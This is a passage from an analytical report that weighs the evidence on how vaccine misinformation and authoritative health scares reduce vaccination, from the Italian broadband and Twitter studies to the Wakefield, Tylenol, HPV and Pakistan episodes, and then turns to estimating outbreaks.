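The results for other vaccines make the finding harder to interpret. The ruling concerned MMR, but the estimated falls for polio (1.23 points) and hepatitis B (1.55) were about as large as the fall for MMR. A scare about one vaccine can make parents suspicious of all of them, so these falls could be real effects. But the estimate for *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a cause of meningitis, was only 0.73 points and not statistically significant. Carrieri and colleagues suggest that misinformation mostly concerned compulsory vaccines, in which they include MMR, while the *Haemophilus* vaccine was only recommended.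 However, *Vax Populi* (Giaccherini, Kopinska and Rovigatti, 2022) reports that MMR was also only recommended until 2017. It also reports that Italian children often get the hepatitis B and *Haemophilus* vaccines in the same injection. In that case, the gap between the estimates for those two vaccines is probably mostly noise.

The way the model handles time is a more serious weakness. Carrieri and colleagues had so few observations that they modelled nationwide change as a straight line from 2006 to 2016 instead of adjusting for each year separately. Broadband coverage grew by about six points a year. If uptake everywhere had been steady until 2012 and had then fallen by 0.9 points a year for any reason, the model would have attributed the fall to broadband and produced a figure close to 1.44. National uptake of both MMR and the combined injection did decline after 2012. But the study also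 includes a graph in which uptake fell more steeply in regions with above-median broadband, so differences between regions probably account for some of the result.

In England, the estimated effect of broadband on MMR vaccination changes direction with the method used. *Information and Vaccine Hesitancy* (Amaral-Garcia, Nardotto and colleagues, 2024) linked records from about 100 family doctors' practices, covering 3,763 small areas between 2000 and 2011, to the spread of broadband. A simple regression suggested that broadband raised vaccination. The researchers suspected that this was because better-off areas got connected sooner, so they used the previous year's rainfall as an instrument for broadband. With that method, an increase of 25 percentage points in the share of households with broadband lowered the share of children aged 0 to 1 who got a first dose by 23.8%.

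That 23.8% is a relative change. On average, 36% of children in this age group got a first dose in a given year, partly because doctors offer it at around 13 months. The fall is therefore about 8.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 17 points.

Even 8.6 points looks too high. Broadband spread from under 10% of households to nearly 70% over the period, which at this rate would have cut first-dose vaccination by about 20 points. But vaccination fell in the early 2000s and then recovered while broadband was spreading rapidly, with the first-dose share passing 40%. For the estimate to be right, something else would have had to raise vaccination by more than 20 points at the same time. The broadband figures for 2000 to 2005 are also a model's predictions, and the objection about rain and clinics applies to the instrument. Amaral-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge the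 instrument's shortcomings and cite a critique that, according to its title, covers 194 ways in which studies using weather may break the rule that an instrument affects the outcome only through the cause being studied.

The English effect was somewhat larger in less deprived areas and in areas with more highly skilled workers. This fits earlier research in which better-educated parents reacted more strongly to the claim that MMR causes autism, and gives some reason to think the rainfall result isn't pure noise.

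Neither study measured what people read. The Italian figures count households that could get a connection, whether or not they paid for one. Families with broadband could read false posts about autism, but also newspaper reports of the Rimini ruling and official advice to vaccinate. Broadband also changes other parts of life, and Amaral-Garcia and colleagues cite studies in which it affected caesarean rates, fertility among educated women and participation in civic life. A parent who spends less time with neighbours may hear less often that the neighbours' children have had the vaccine. The broadband studies therefore estimate the effect of internet access during a vaccine scare, and misinformation accounts for an unknown share of that effect.

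### Following the tweets in Italy

Giaccherini and colleagues came closer to measuring the content itself. They collected about two million Italian tweets about vaccines from 2013 to 2018 and trained a language model to label each one as anti-vaccine or not. They could place 830,253 of the tweets, by 80,471 users, in one of 4,220 municipalities. For each year, they scored each user by the percentage of their vaccine tweets that were anti-vaccine. The average was about 30%. They then compared local scores with vaccination records and hospital admissions.

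People who already distrust vaccines choose to follow others who agree with them, so a user's feed is a poor measure of outside influence. The researchers therefore used the opinions of friends of friends as an instrument. Suppose a mother in Bologna follows a colleague, who follows an anti-vaccine activist. If the colleague likes or retweets the activist's posts, they can appear in the mother's feed although she never chose to follow the activist. The researchers counted only friends whom the user had followed before first tweeting about vaccines and who wrote no original tweets about vaccines. When the average score of these indirect contacts rose by one point, the user's own score rose by about 0.7.

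Across municipalities, a 10-point rise in the average anti-vaccine score lowered MMR uptake by 0.43 percentage points, from an average of 89.5%. The uncertainty range for this estimate is from just above zero to about 0.84 percentage points. A simple regression gave a drop of only 0.05 percentage points, so nearly all of the estimated effect depends on the instrumental variable.

The instrument may not remove the bias that arises because people choose to follow like-minded users. Someone who distrusts doctors may follow a fan of alternative medicine who follows anti-vaccine activists, so users may resemble their friends' friends too. Giaccherini and colleagues partly tested for shared local influences by leaving out friends of friends in the user's own municipality, which barely changed the estimate (0.42 points). Adjusting for populist local governments, a regional vaccine mandate and a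 change in Twitter's algorithm gave estimates between 0.47 and 0.55 points. These checks make a purely local explanation less likely, but they can't rule out similarities between friends who live far apart.

The researchers found no significant effect on vaccines that false stories had not targeted, and they treat this as support for their explanation. This support is weaker than it appears because the estimated fall for meningococcal vaccines was 0.40 points, almost the same as for MMR, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points either side. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to determine whether the effect was confined to MMR.

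The people who tweeted were also not the same group as the parents who made the decisions. Half of the users in the sample tweeted about vaccines only once, and many parents never used Twitter. The study assumes that anti-vaccine persuasion on Twitter reflects the pressure on parents from other online and offline media. The 0.43 points are best read as the effect of local opinion being more hostile to vaccines, as measured on Twitter.

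Each additional point of exposure to anti-vaccine content lowered a user's chance of tweeting only in favour of vaccines by about 0.8 percentage points and raised the chance of tweeting only against them by about 0.5. At least among people who tweet about vaccines, some supporters were open to persuasion, which bears on the worry that anti-vaccine content mostly reaches people who have already decided.

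### Hospital admissions and costs in Italy

The same study used records from 2013 to 2016 to estimate effects on hospital admissions for vaccine-preventable diseases. The main results concern people the childhood vaccination programme did not target, such as infants under one, pregnant women and patients with weakened immune systems.

| Effect of a 10-point rise in the anti-vaccine score, per 100,000 residents | Extra admissions | Usual number | Extra cost |
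|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people, all vaccine-preventable diseases | 2.1 | 22.2 | €7,311 |
| Vulnerable people, measles, mumps and rubella only | 2.3 | 5.0 | €7,221 |
| Children aged 1 to 10, measles, mumps and rubella only | 1.5 | 3.0 | €3,669 |

The €7,311 is an 11% increase in hospital spending on these patients for vaccine-preventable diseases. For a country of 60 million people, this would be about €4.4 million a year. That covers only hospital treatment, not deaths, lost work or the cost of controlling outbreaks. The estimate of 2.1 admissions is also imprecise, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

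The extra admissions are hard to reconcile with the fall in uptake. Italy had roughly 800 births a year per 100,000 residents at the time, so a fall of 0.43 percentage points means about three or four more children born each year missed the vaccine. The study's estimates for measles, mumps and rubella add up to nearly four extra admissions among vulnerable people and young children. That is about one extra admission per missed vaccination, far more than a missed dose would normally cause.

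Several years of missed vaccinations could have built up before an outbreak, and one unvaccinated child can infect many people. Causation could also run partly the other way, since measles outbreaks put people in hospital and start arguments about vaccines on Twitter. An assessor should therefore not divide the hospital figure by the uptake figure to get the harm per lost vaccination.

### An American estimate that shrank

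Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) tried to count the COVID-19 vaccinations lost because of anti-vaccine tweets in the United States. They identified 2.2 million such tweets that they could trace to a county. For each county, they then measured which counties' COVID-19 tweets its users retweeted. A county had high exposure if its users often retweeted posts from counties that produced many anti-vaccine tweets. They added this measure to an epidemic model that divided uninfected people into those willing and those unwilling to get vaccinated. They then estimated how quickly people went from willing to unwilling as exposure rose.

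The relationship disappeared when the researchers shuffled the exposure data among counties, which suggests the geographical pattern mattered. The pattern of retweets was also unrelated to the pattern of Facebook friendships, so Facebook is a less likely explanation. But people choose what to retweet, and those in a county that was turning against vaccines might have retweeted more from counties that already had. The researchers adjusted for this tendency in their model, so the result depends on whether the model describes it correctly. They also assumed that nothing affected both exposure to the tweets and the availability of vaccines.

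*Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths*, published in January 2026, estimates that anti-vaccine tweets led about 14,000 people to refuse vaccination between February and August 2021. The 2024 draft of the paper had estimated about 750,000, with a 95% interval from 572,000 to 926,000.

The new figure is about 54 times smaller than the old one and far below the lower bound of the old interval. Such an interval shows how uncertain the estimate is assuming the model and data are right, so it doesn't account for errors in either. The same is true of the margins of error in the European studies.

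### What correlations can and cannot show

The most widely cited figure on vaccine disinformation comes from *Social media and vaccine hesitancy* (2020), in which Wilson and Wiysonge compared 166 countries using vaccination data and a five-point rating of foreign disinformation on social media. Each additional point on the scale was associated with a drop of 2 percentage points in average uptake "year over year". If that drop recurred annually, a country one point higher on the scale would lose 10 percentage points in five years.

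The rating measures how often foreign governments spread false information of any kind in a country, not just about vaccines, on a scale from "never or almost never" to "extremely often". The researchers explain this in an article for The Conversation, *Misinformation on social media fuels vaccine hesitancy*. Foreign governments may well target countries in political crisis or at war, where clinics close and people lose trust in the state. Vaccination would then fall there even if no foreign account mentioned vaccines.

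In *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal*, Pierri, Perry and colleagues (2022) measured how often US Twitter users linked to low-credibility websites in tweets about vaccines. States whose users shared more of these links had lower daily vaccination rates in late March 2021. The researchers estimated a difference of about 20% between the states with the least and the most misinformation. They also studied 548 counties, but had only survey answers about hesitancy for them, so these results do not show an effect on uptake.

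Reverse causation could produce this pattern, because people who have already decided against a vaccine are more likely to post links attacking it. The study measured what users shared, not what they saw. A 2026 survey of American adults has a similar weakness. Technology Networks' *The news we consume influences our views on vaccines* reports that respondents who relied on doctors for health information were less hesitant about vaccines, but a parent who has argued with the family doctor over vaccines will probably stop relying on doctors.

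Pierri and colleagues tried to establish the direction of the relationship with a Granger test, which checks whether past misinformation improves a forecast of hesitancy based on past hesitancy alone. At the county level, it did, with a lag of two to six days. That makes simple reverse causation less likely, but a third event could still have caused both. For example, a news report about a side effect might lead to angry tweets the same afternoon and change survey answers later in the week. The researchers say their analysis does not demonstrate causation.

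Political identity is harder to separate from misinformation. In the state data, a higher Republican vote share was associated with both more misinformation and lower uptake. Pierri's team adjusted for vote share, but they had only 50 states to compare, and vote share is a poor measure of how strongly voters felt about the vaccine. *A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates* (Dong, Nixon and Gardner, 2024) used the same Twitter measure in 855 counties and found no significant link with the share of people still unvaccinated in December 2021. It adjusted for more factors, including income, earlier MMR uptake and television viewing, and Republican vote share was the strongest predictor.

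The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. Pierri's team looked at the pace of vaccination during one week in March, and Dong and colleagues looked at who still had no dose nine months later. Misinformation could have delayed people who eventually got vaccinated. But given the later result, the 20% difference is hard to defend as an estimate of lasting refusals.

Data on areas can also mislead about individuals. Suppose that in one county 40% of adults see anti-vaccine posts and 60% get vaccinated, while in another 10% see the posts and 75% get vaccinated. Within each county, people who saw the posts may have been vaccinated exactly as often as those who did not. The posts would then have changed nobody's decision, and the gap between the counties would have some other cause. But comparing only the county totals would suggest that seeing the posts cuts a person's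 chance of vaccination by 50 points, because 30 points more exposure goes with 15 points less uptake.

Surveys of individuals avoid that mistake but can find the opposite relationship. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Social Media Use Is Associated with More Frequent Vaccination* reports that Americans who used social media more also got vaccinated more. Total social media use is a very crude measure of exposure to misinformation, since it also includes seeing appointment reminders and friends' vaccination photos.

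These weaknesses matter because there is so little evidence on behaviour. The consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues relies mainly on the 166-country comparison and the Italian broadband study as evidence of how misinformation affects vaccine uptake.

### A range for the assessor

The studies express exposure in different units, so their estimates can't be averaged.

| Source | Change in exposure | Estimated fall in uptake |
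|---|---|---|
| Amaral-Garcia and colleagues | 10 points more households with broadband | 3.4 points (first dose, ages 0 to 1) |
| *Social media and vaccine hesitancy* | One step up a five-point disinformation scale | 2 points |
| Carrieri and colleagues | 10 points more broadband coverage after the ruling | 1.44 points |
| Giaccherini and colleagues | 10-point rise in the local anti-vaccine score | 0.43 points |
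| Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2024 draft | All anti-vaccine tweets over six months | 0.23 points of the US population |
| *Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths* | The same tweets | 0.004 points of the US population |

The two studies of tweets deserve the most weight because they measured content. To use their results in the formula, we have to convert them into its middle factor, the fall in the probability of vaccination per exposed person. The Italian estimate is the easiest to convert. If a more hostile climate of opinion reaches every parent in a town, the fall of 0.43 percentage points in uptake is also the average fall per parent. The American estimates require the number of people who saw anti-vaccine tweets. If that number were 50 million, a figure invented for illustration, the published total of 14,000 refusals would be a fall of about 0.03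 points per person, and the draft's 750,000 would be a fall of 1.5 points. The Facebook study's extrapolation to 3 million lost vaccinations comes to about 1.3 points per user.

An assessor could defend a range from zero to 1.5 points per exposed person, with a central value of about 0.2. The central value is a judgement between the published American figure and the Italian one. The range includes zero because the Italian margin of error nearly reaches it and the American estimate has already shrunk so much. Values well above 1.5 would be hard to justify for content on one platform. Carrieri and colleagues cite research in which British MMR uptake fell by just over five points in five years during the autism scare, a fall that included the effects of newspapers and television.

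This range is for people who see vaccine-skeptical content repeatedly over several months. A single post should get a much smaller value. The range also covers more than falsehoods, because the software in both Twitter studies sorted tweets by their attitude to vaccines, regardless of the tweets' accuracy. An assessor who wants the effect of false and misleading claims alone should use a lower value.

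Some of the vaccinations counted as lost will only be delayed. Carrieri and colleagues used uptake at 24 months, so a child who got the MMR vaccine at three would count as unvaccinated in their data. That child was at risk for a year or so, while a child whose parents never agree to the vaccine remains at risk until infection or a later vaccination. An assessor who counts both as permanent losses will overestimate the amount of disease.

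## Separating the message from the authority of its source

Several well-known health scares preceded falls in vaccination far larger than the 0.2 points suggested above for people who see skeptical content over several months. In most of these scares, a source with authority made or endorsed the claim: a leading medical journal in Britain, a court in Rimini, a health ministry in Japan. A person who uses an AI model to write false articles under an invented name can copy such a claim but lacks that authority. If the authority caused most of the fall in vaccination, an assessor who borrows figures from these scares will overestimate the harm that person could cause.

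A powerful source can increase a claim's effect in several ways. News outlets repeat what a president says, so the claim reaches more people, and some of them believe it more readily because of who said it. A government can also change what doctors and clinics do, which affects even parents who never heard the claim. The cleanest way to separate these effects would be to show randomly chosen parents the same claim under different names and check their children's vaccination records a year later. Trials of misinformation have not tracked participants' later medical care, so the evidence comes from real episodes in which the claim, the source and the audience all differed.

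In the Facebook study, mainstream headlines were not significantly more persuasive than those from low-quality sites, which may mean that reach matters more than the source's name. But a newspaper's name above a headline carries less authority than a family doctor's advice.

### The Wakefield scare in Britain

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that described 12 children and raised the possibility of a link between the MMR vaccine, autism and bowel disease. Large studies later found no such link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

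*MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom* (Torracinta, Tanner and Vanderslott, 2021) reports that uptake of the first MMR dose fell from 95% in 1995 to about 80% in 2003. *Parents' champions vs. vested interests*, a study of whom British parents believed about MMR, reports coverage as low as 58% in some parts of the country. Other accounts put the national fall at anywhere from just over five points in five years to 19 points (from 92% to 73%), probably because they use different dates and age groups. The 15-point fall can't all be the effect of Wakefield's 1998 paper, because it is measured from 1995, though he had been publishing claims against the vaccine since 1993. It also includes the effect of years of alarming newspaper stories.

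Some of the children who missed MMR were still protected against measles. Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth (2011), in *Anatomy of a health scare*, compared uptake across local health authority areas and found that it fell faster where more parents had stayed in education past 18. They also found signs that wealthier parents paid for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines instead. A child vaccinated this way would still count as a lost MMR vaccination. But in the better-educated areas, uptake of vaccines that were not part of the scare also fell relative to other areas, which suggests the scare did some harm that MMR figures leave out.

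Educated parents may have reacted most because a paper in *The Lancet* impressed them more, or because they read more newspapers. The education gradient that Anderberg and colleagues found fits both explanations equally well, so it doesn't show whether the journal's reputation or the amount of coverage made parents react.

A local newspaper provides better evidence on the effect of press coverage. The *South Wales Evening Post* ran a three-month campaign questioning MMR. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks* reports that uptake in the areas the newspaper served dropped significantly compared with the local average. Families in neighbouring areas had much the same national news and official advice, so the campaign is a plausible cause. The newspaper had an established readership but no scientific standing.

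The government's authority also failed to end the scare. British officials quickly tried to reassure parents, but *Parents' champions vs. vested interests* cites interviews in which parents remained unconvinced by the Department of Health. First-dose uptake recovered slowly, with the help of several catch-up campaigns, and did not pass 95% until 2016.

### How the scare reached American parents

The same paper had a much smaller effect in the United States. In an early version of a study, the economist Lenisa Chang found that MMR vaccination fell by about two percentage points in 1999 and 2000, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vaccinations of U.S. Children Declined after Publication of Now-Refuted Autism Risk* (2012). The published version, *Information, education, and health behaviors* (Chang, 2018), compares MMR with other childhood vaccines, so its estimate excludes anything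 that affected all of them equally. Chang found that the scare also reduced uptake of the other vaccines, which would mean the comparison understates the total loss.

Mothers with more education again reacted more strongly, and the gap between them and other mothers was wider in states where the media covered the controversy more. In the UK the gap closed after researchers refuted the link, but in the US it persisted. *Confirmatory Bias in Health Decisions* reports that the children of college-educated mothers accounted for a lasting trend towards late MMR vaccination between 1998 and 2011. Negative information strengthened these mothers' suspicions more than positive information weakened them.

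Michael Smith and colleagues compared the immunisation records of 215,643 children with the number of news stories about MMR and autism, Infection Control Today reports. Nearly one child in 50 missed the vaccine in the two years after Wakefield's paper, and as many as one in 40 did in private practices. Heavy coverage in the mainstream American press began almost two years after the paper, when missed vaccinations were already falling, and the coverage did not reverse the decline. The researchers suggest that some doctors who knew of the paper hesitated to give the vaccine. If they are right, the journal's reputation among doctors reduced vaccination when news stories did not, and an anonymous article would have had no comparable effect.

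This explanation has two weaknesses. Smith's team attributed a missed MMR vaccination to the scare only if the child was up to date with other vaccines, which leaves out families who became suspicious of vaccines in general. The timing of the coverage is also disputed. Motta and Stecula (2021), in *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism*, analysed 674 news stories and found that American coverage of MMR became about 10% more negative within weeks of the paper. They also found about 70 more reports a month of suspected MMR injuries in a federal database, with no comparable increase for the *Haemophilus* vaccine, which Wakefield had not criticised. Doctors file these reports in consultation with parents, so the increase could have started with either.

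### Television without official backing

By 2007 the Institute of Medicine, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had all rejected the link between vaccines and autism. That year, a federal court heard cases brought by parents who blamed vaccines for their children's autism, and celebrities such as the actress Jenny McCarthy took up the claim. Tangvatcharapong (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccine Misinformation*, counted stories on six American television networks that repeated the claim without saying it was false. The number rose from an average of 7.5 a year between 2001 and 2006 to 33 in 2007 and 79.5 in 2008.

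Everyone in the country could see these stories, so Tangvatcharapong looked for parents who would be more sensitive to them. The most sensitive group was families with a firstborn son and a mother aged 30 or over, while the least sensitive group had none of these characteristics. After the surge in coverage, sensitive parents became 3.3 percentage points less likely than the others to have vaccinated a child against MMR by 15 months, and 4.1 points less likely by 29 months. At least some children therefore went more than a year without the vaccine. Uptake of other vaccines changed little.

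The comparison probably understates the effect, because the least sensitive parents watched television too. It could also reflect anything else that changed for older mothers of firstborn sons around 2007, such as growing awareness of autism, which is more common in boys. There were no similar falls for other vaccines, which makes a general change in parenting less likely but doesn't rule out a growing fear of autism that parents came to associate with MMR.

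Tangvatcharapong contrasts this episode with the Italian one, in which a court had endorsed the claim, and concludes that false claims in the media can influence people as much as information that seems reliable. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from the two studies, because one measures the effect of broadband coverage across regions and the other compares two kinds of family, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared. The American claim also had some authority behind it, since *The Lancet* had yet to retract Wakefield's paper and court hearings gave the accusation an official setting. McCarthy's appearances on three programmes alone reached an estimated 15 to 20 million viewers. The claim did not need official endorsement to influence people, but it may have needed an audience of that size.

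Studies of television during the COVID-19 pandemic do better at separating what presenters said from who they were. In *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020), Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues compared two Fox News programmes whose hosts both had large, loyal audiences. In February 2020, Tucker Carlson was warning viewers about the virus while Sean Hannity played it down. The researchers used differences in local viewing habits to estimate what happened where more people watched Hannity relative to Carlson. A one-standard-deviation increase in Hannity's relative audience was associated with roughly a third more cases in mid-March and about a quarter more deaths two weeks later. Because the two hosts had similar standing, the difference suggests that what a trusted presenter says matters.

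Channel numbers provide another natural experiment. Cable companies place the same channel at different positions in different towns, and channels with low numbers get more viewers because people flick upwards from the bottom of the list. Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2020), in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, used these differences to show that people stayed at home less where more of them watched Fox News. Pinna, Picard and Goessmann (2022) used the same approach in *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* and found that more Fox viewing lowered vaccination from about May 2021. These studies measure the effect of watching more of a whole channel, including its accurate reports and its politics, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a stranger posting the same false claim on Facebook.

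### The White House briefing of September 2025

On 22 September 2025, President Donald Trump told pregnant women at a White House briefing to avoid the painkiller acetaminophen (Tylenol, or paracetamol outside the US), saying it raised the risk of autism. Officials also promoted leucovorin, a form of vitamin B9, as a treatment for autism. Some earlier studies had suggested a link between acetaminophen and autism, but the strongest evidence does not support one. Scientific American's *Tylenol orders in pregnant people plummeted* (2026) describes a study of nearly 2.5 million Swedish children that found no difference in autism between siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. Cunningham (2026), in *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again*, describes another sibling comparison that found no link.

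In a research letter published in *The Lancet* in March 2026, Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett examined prescribing after the White House autism briefing. They used a database of American medical records and interrupted time series analysis, which compares what happened after an event with a projection of the earlier trend. Between the briefing and 7 December, emergency departments ordered acetaminophen for pregnant patients about 10% less often than the earlier trend predicted. Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* gives a drop of 16% in the first month and a maximum drop of 20% in the third week. Orders for non-pregnant women of the same age did not change significantly. New leucovorin prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 were 71% higher than expected.

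Leucovorin had the larger percentage change because doctors had rarely prescribed it to children, but acetaminophen had the larger absolute change. HealthDay (2026) reports 22.5 fewer acetaminophen orders per 1,000 visits by pregnant patients, or about 2,000 fewer orders across 88,857 visits. Leucovorin prescriptions rose by 17.5 per 100,000 visits, or about 1,500 extra prescriptions across 8.6 million visits.

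A separate study in *Pediatrics* found a much larger increase in leucovorin prescriptions. CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol* reports that weekly prescriptions for children up to age 10 rose from 385 in February 2025 to 5,575 after the briefing, an increase of 1,348%. That comparison starts seven months before the briefing, so it includes any growth in between. Faust and Barnett allowed for the existing trend and counted only new prescriptions, so their 71% is the better estimate of what changed in September.

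According to Gizmodo's *Trump and RFK Jr. Told Pregnant Women to Stop Using Tylenol*, Faust and Barnett wrote in their paper that "causal claims cannot be made". The whole country heard about the briefing at once, so there was no unexposed region for comparison, and anything else that changed in late September could have contributed to the changes. The briefing also came with new FDA recommendations, so the study cannot separate the effect of the president's words from that of the agency's action. HealthDay's report goes further than the researchers, stating that the briefing "resulted in" the changes.

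Still, a causal link is likely. Emergency departments' use of opioids and a common intravenous fluid in pregnant women did not change. Prescriptions of folic acid, a close relative of leucovorin, did not change either, according to Psychiatric News' *Trump Spoke About Autism; Doctors Apparently Listened* (2026). An unrelated cause would have had to reduce acetaminophen use in pregnant women and increase leucovorin prescriptions for children, starting in the same week, without affecting these other treatments.

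The recovery is harder to interpret. Acetaminophen orders began to rise in late November, and NHPR's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026) quotes an epidemiologist who found this reassuring. But colds and flu increase acetaminophen use every winter, and epocrates' *White House autism stance tied to acetaminophen, leucovorin prescribing shifts* (2026) points out that the model did not adjust for this. Part of the apparent recovery could therefore be seasonal. Leucovorin prescriptions had not returned to normal by early December.

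The study also does not show whether patients refused the drug after the briefing, doctors stopped offering it, or both. The data exclude the acetaminophen that women take at home, which accounts for most use. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's health suffered, although an untreated fever in pregnancy can harm the fetus.

The president's claims were not new. Acetaminophen had been under suspicion for years and leucovorin had received media coverage in February, but the sharp changes came when the president spoke. This suggests that his authority mattered, but he also had an enormous audience. Google searches that combined acetaminophen with autism and pregnancy rose 1,322% above the expected level in the following two weeks. The FDA later issued a written statement that substantially corrected what officials had said at the briefing, but it attracted little media attention.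 A government agency's authority apparently had much less effect when its message reached few people.

### Japan and Pakistan

In June 2013, after news reports of girls with chronic pain and other symptoms, Japan's health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. The vaccine remained free, but *Impact of HPV vaccine hesitancy on cervical cancer in Japan* (Simms, Hanley and colleagues, 2020) reports that uptake fell from about 70% to below 1%. A survey of about 30,000 young women in the city of Nagoya later found no link between the vaccine and the reported symptoms, but the ministry did not resume its recommendation until April 2022.

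Misinformation can't account for the whole collapse. When the ministry suspended its recommendation, local authorities stopped sending families individual notices about the vaccine, so some girls probably missed it because they were never notified. The news reports had also started before the suspension, and the national figures don't show how far uptake would have fallen if the ministry had kept its recommendation.

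Ireland gives a rough idea of how far uptake can fall while the government still recommends a vaccine. A parents' group there campaigned against the HPV vaccine from 2015, describing similar symptoms in teenage girls. Uptake fell from about 87% to about 50% in two years, then began to recover after health organisations coordinated a response. The two countries differ in many ways, but the size of the Irish fall is strong evidence that unofficial sources can also cause a serious scare.

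In Pakistan, the most damaging part of the story was true. While searching for Osama bin Laden in 2011, the CIA paid a doctor to run a sham hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, hoping to get DNA from people in a suspected hideout. Newspapers revealed the operation that July. The Pakistani Taliban used it as evidence for their propaganda that vaccinators were foreign spies and vaccination was a plot against Muslims.

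Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children born before and after the disclosure in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 12% to 20% for each additional standard deviation of support. The assumption of parallel trends is doubtful if violence or attacks on health workers increased more in some districts than in others. The estimate combines the effects of the news and the propaganda. No comparison group heard the Taliban's claims without the true story behind them, so the effect of the claims alone is unknown.

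### Comparing the cases

| Case | Source | Truth of the claim | Speed | Size | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR in the UK | Medical journal, then newspapers | False | Years | First-dose uptake from 95% to about 80% | More than a decade |
| MMR in the US after 1998 | Medical journal, perhaps through doctors | False | Within two years | About 2 points | Partial; the education gap persisted |
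| MMR on US television, 2007 | Celebrities and court hearings | Already refuted | Within a few years | 3.3 to 4.1 points among sensitive parents | Gap still present at 29 months of age |
| Acetaminophen | President and health officials | Contradicted by the best studies | Days | 10% fewer orders | Began after two months, perhaps seasonal |
| Leucovorin | President and health officials | Little evidence of benefit | Days | 71% more new prescriptions | None by early December |
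| HPV vaccine in Japan | News reports, then health ministry | Real symptoms, no link shown | Months | From about 70% to below 1% | Recommendation resumed after nine years |
| HPV vaccine in Ireland | Parents' group | Real symptoms, no link shown | Two years | From about 87% to about 50% | Began within about two years |
| Vaccines in Pakistan | News reports, then Taliban | True event, false conclusions | Months | 12% to 20% per standard deviation of Islamist support | Not established |

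The effect of the White House briefing appeared much faster than any other in the table, partly because of the decision people faced. A patient can refuse a painkiller the same evening, whereas parents make a decision about MMR only when their child reaches the right age. A scare about a childhood vaccine therefore takes months to appear in the records, whoever starts it. The same difference makes it misleading to compare a 10% fall in painkiller orders with a 15-point fall in vaccination.

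How false a claim was seems to have made little difference. Television stories reduced MMR uptake after three government or scientific bodies had rejected the claim, while the Pakistani propaganda was persuasive because it drew on something the CIA had really done. Every source in the table had either a large audience or people's trust, and usually both. However, researchers study scares that became famous. Anonymous posts that nobody believed and official warnings that people ignored had no visible effect on vaccination records, so the table can't show how often anonymous or official sources succeed.

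An assessor should not use any of these figures to estimate the effect of an ordinary false post. The Twitter studies in the previous section are a better guide because most of the users they tracked had no special standing.

### How a person without standing can start a scare

The Irish campaign is the strongest argument against treating anonymous content as harmless. Its members held no office and had no scientific reputation, but they were identifiable parents who spoke about their own daughters, and journalists interviewed them. Someone who used AI to invent such a family would have to maintain the story when reporters asked to meet the daughter. On social media, where few people check, an invented family might be enough to persuade people.

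A person without authority can also fake it. An AI model can write in the style of a medical journal, and fake videos can show real doctors endorsing claims they never made. The source loses this authority once someone exposes the fake, but a parent who has already cancelled an appointment may never see the correction.

In the third route, real authorities pick up the claim. In March 2020 a lawyer and a cryptocurrency investor with a medical degree posted a document online presenting the malaria drug chloroquine as an effective treatment for COVID-19. It named Stanford University's medical school as a collaborator, which Stanford denied. Elon Musk shared the document, one of its authors appeared on Fox News, and within a week President Trump was praising the drug from the White House. The president might have heard of chloroquine anyway, since French and Chinese researchers were already promoting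 it. Still, a document by two people with little standing reached a national audience in days.

The formula can include a national figure's adoption of the claim as a separate scenario. In an invented example, an anonymous campaign reaches 100,000 parents and lowers their probability of vaccinating by 0.2 percentage points, resulting in 200 fewer vaccinations. If a national figure adopted the claim and caused a fall of four percentage points for one year in a country with 600,000 births, there would be 24,000 fewer vaccinations.

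| Chance that a national figure adopts the claim | Expected loss from adoption | Direct loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 | 200 | 202.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24 | 200 | 224 |
| 1 in 100 | 240 | 200 | 440 |

If the chance of adoption is 1 in 100, more than half the expected harm comes from adoption, even though it will almost certainly not happen in any given campaign. Nobody has measured that chance, and it must vary widely with the claim and the political situation. AI adds to this part of the harm only if it makes adoption more likely, and a politician who already wants to blame a vaccine can usually find a suitable article without AI.

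## Converting lost vaccinations into outbreaks and deaths

The harm from a lost vaccination depends heavily on where it happens. An unvaccinated child will probably never be exposed to measles in a town where nearly everyone is immune, but in a school where half the pupils are unvaccinated, that child may catch it in the first outbreak and infect a sibling too young for the vaccine. An assessor therefore has to estimate the formula's last factor separately for each place and disease.

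### Reproduction numbers and the herd immunity threshold

The basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, is unusually high for measles. Stanford infectious disease researcher Nathan Lo puts it at up to 20 in an interview by Savchuk (2025), *Measles may be making a comeback in the U.S.*, though his own model uses 12. The calculations below use 15.

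The effective reproduction number is the average number of people each case infects, given how many are already immune. If everyone mixes evenly and immunity comes only from the vaccine, then:

**Effective number = basic number × (1 − coverage × vaccine effectiveness)**

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2026) estimates that two doses of the MMR vaccine are 97% effective against measles. If 95% of people have had both doses, about 92.2% are immune and 7.8% are not, so each case infects about 1.18 others.

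| Coverage | Share immune | Effective number | Result of one imported case if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.0% | 0.60 | Two or three cases in total |
| 97% | 94.1% | 0.89 | About nine cases in total |
| 95% | 92.2% | 1.18 | Dies out early, or infects about 2% of the population |
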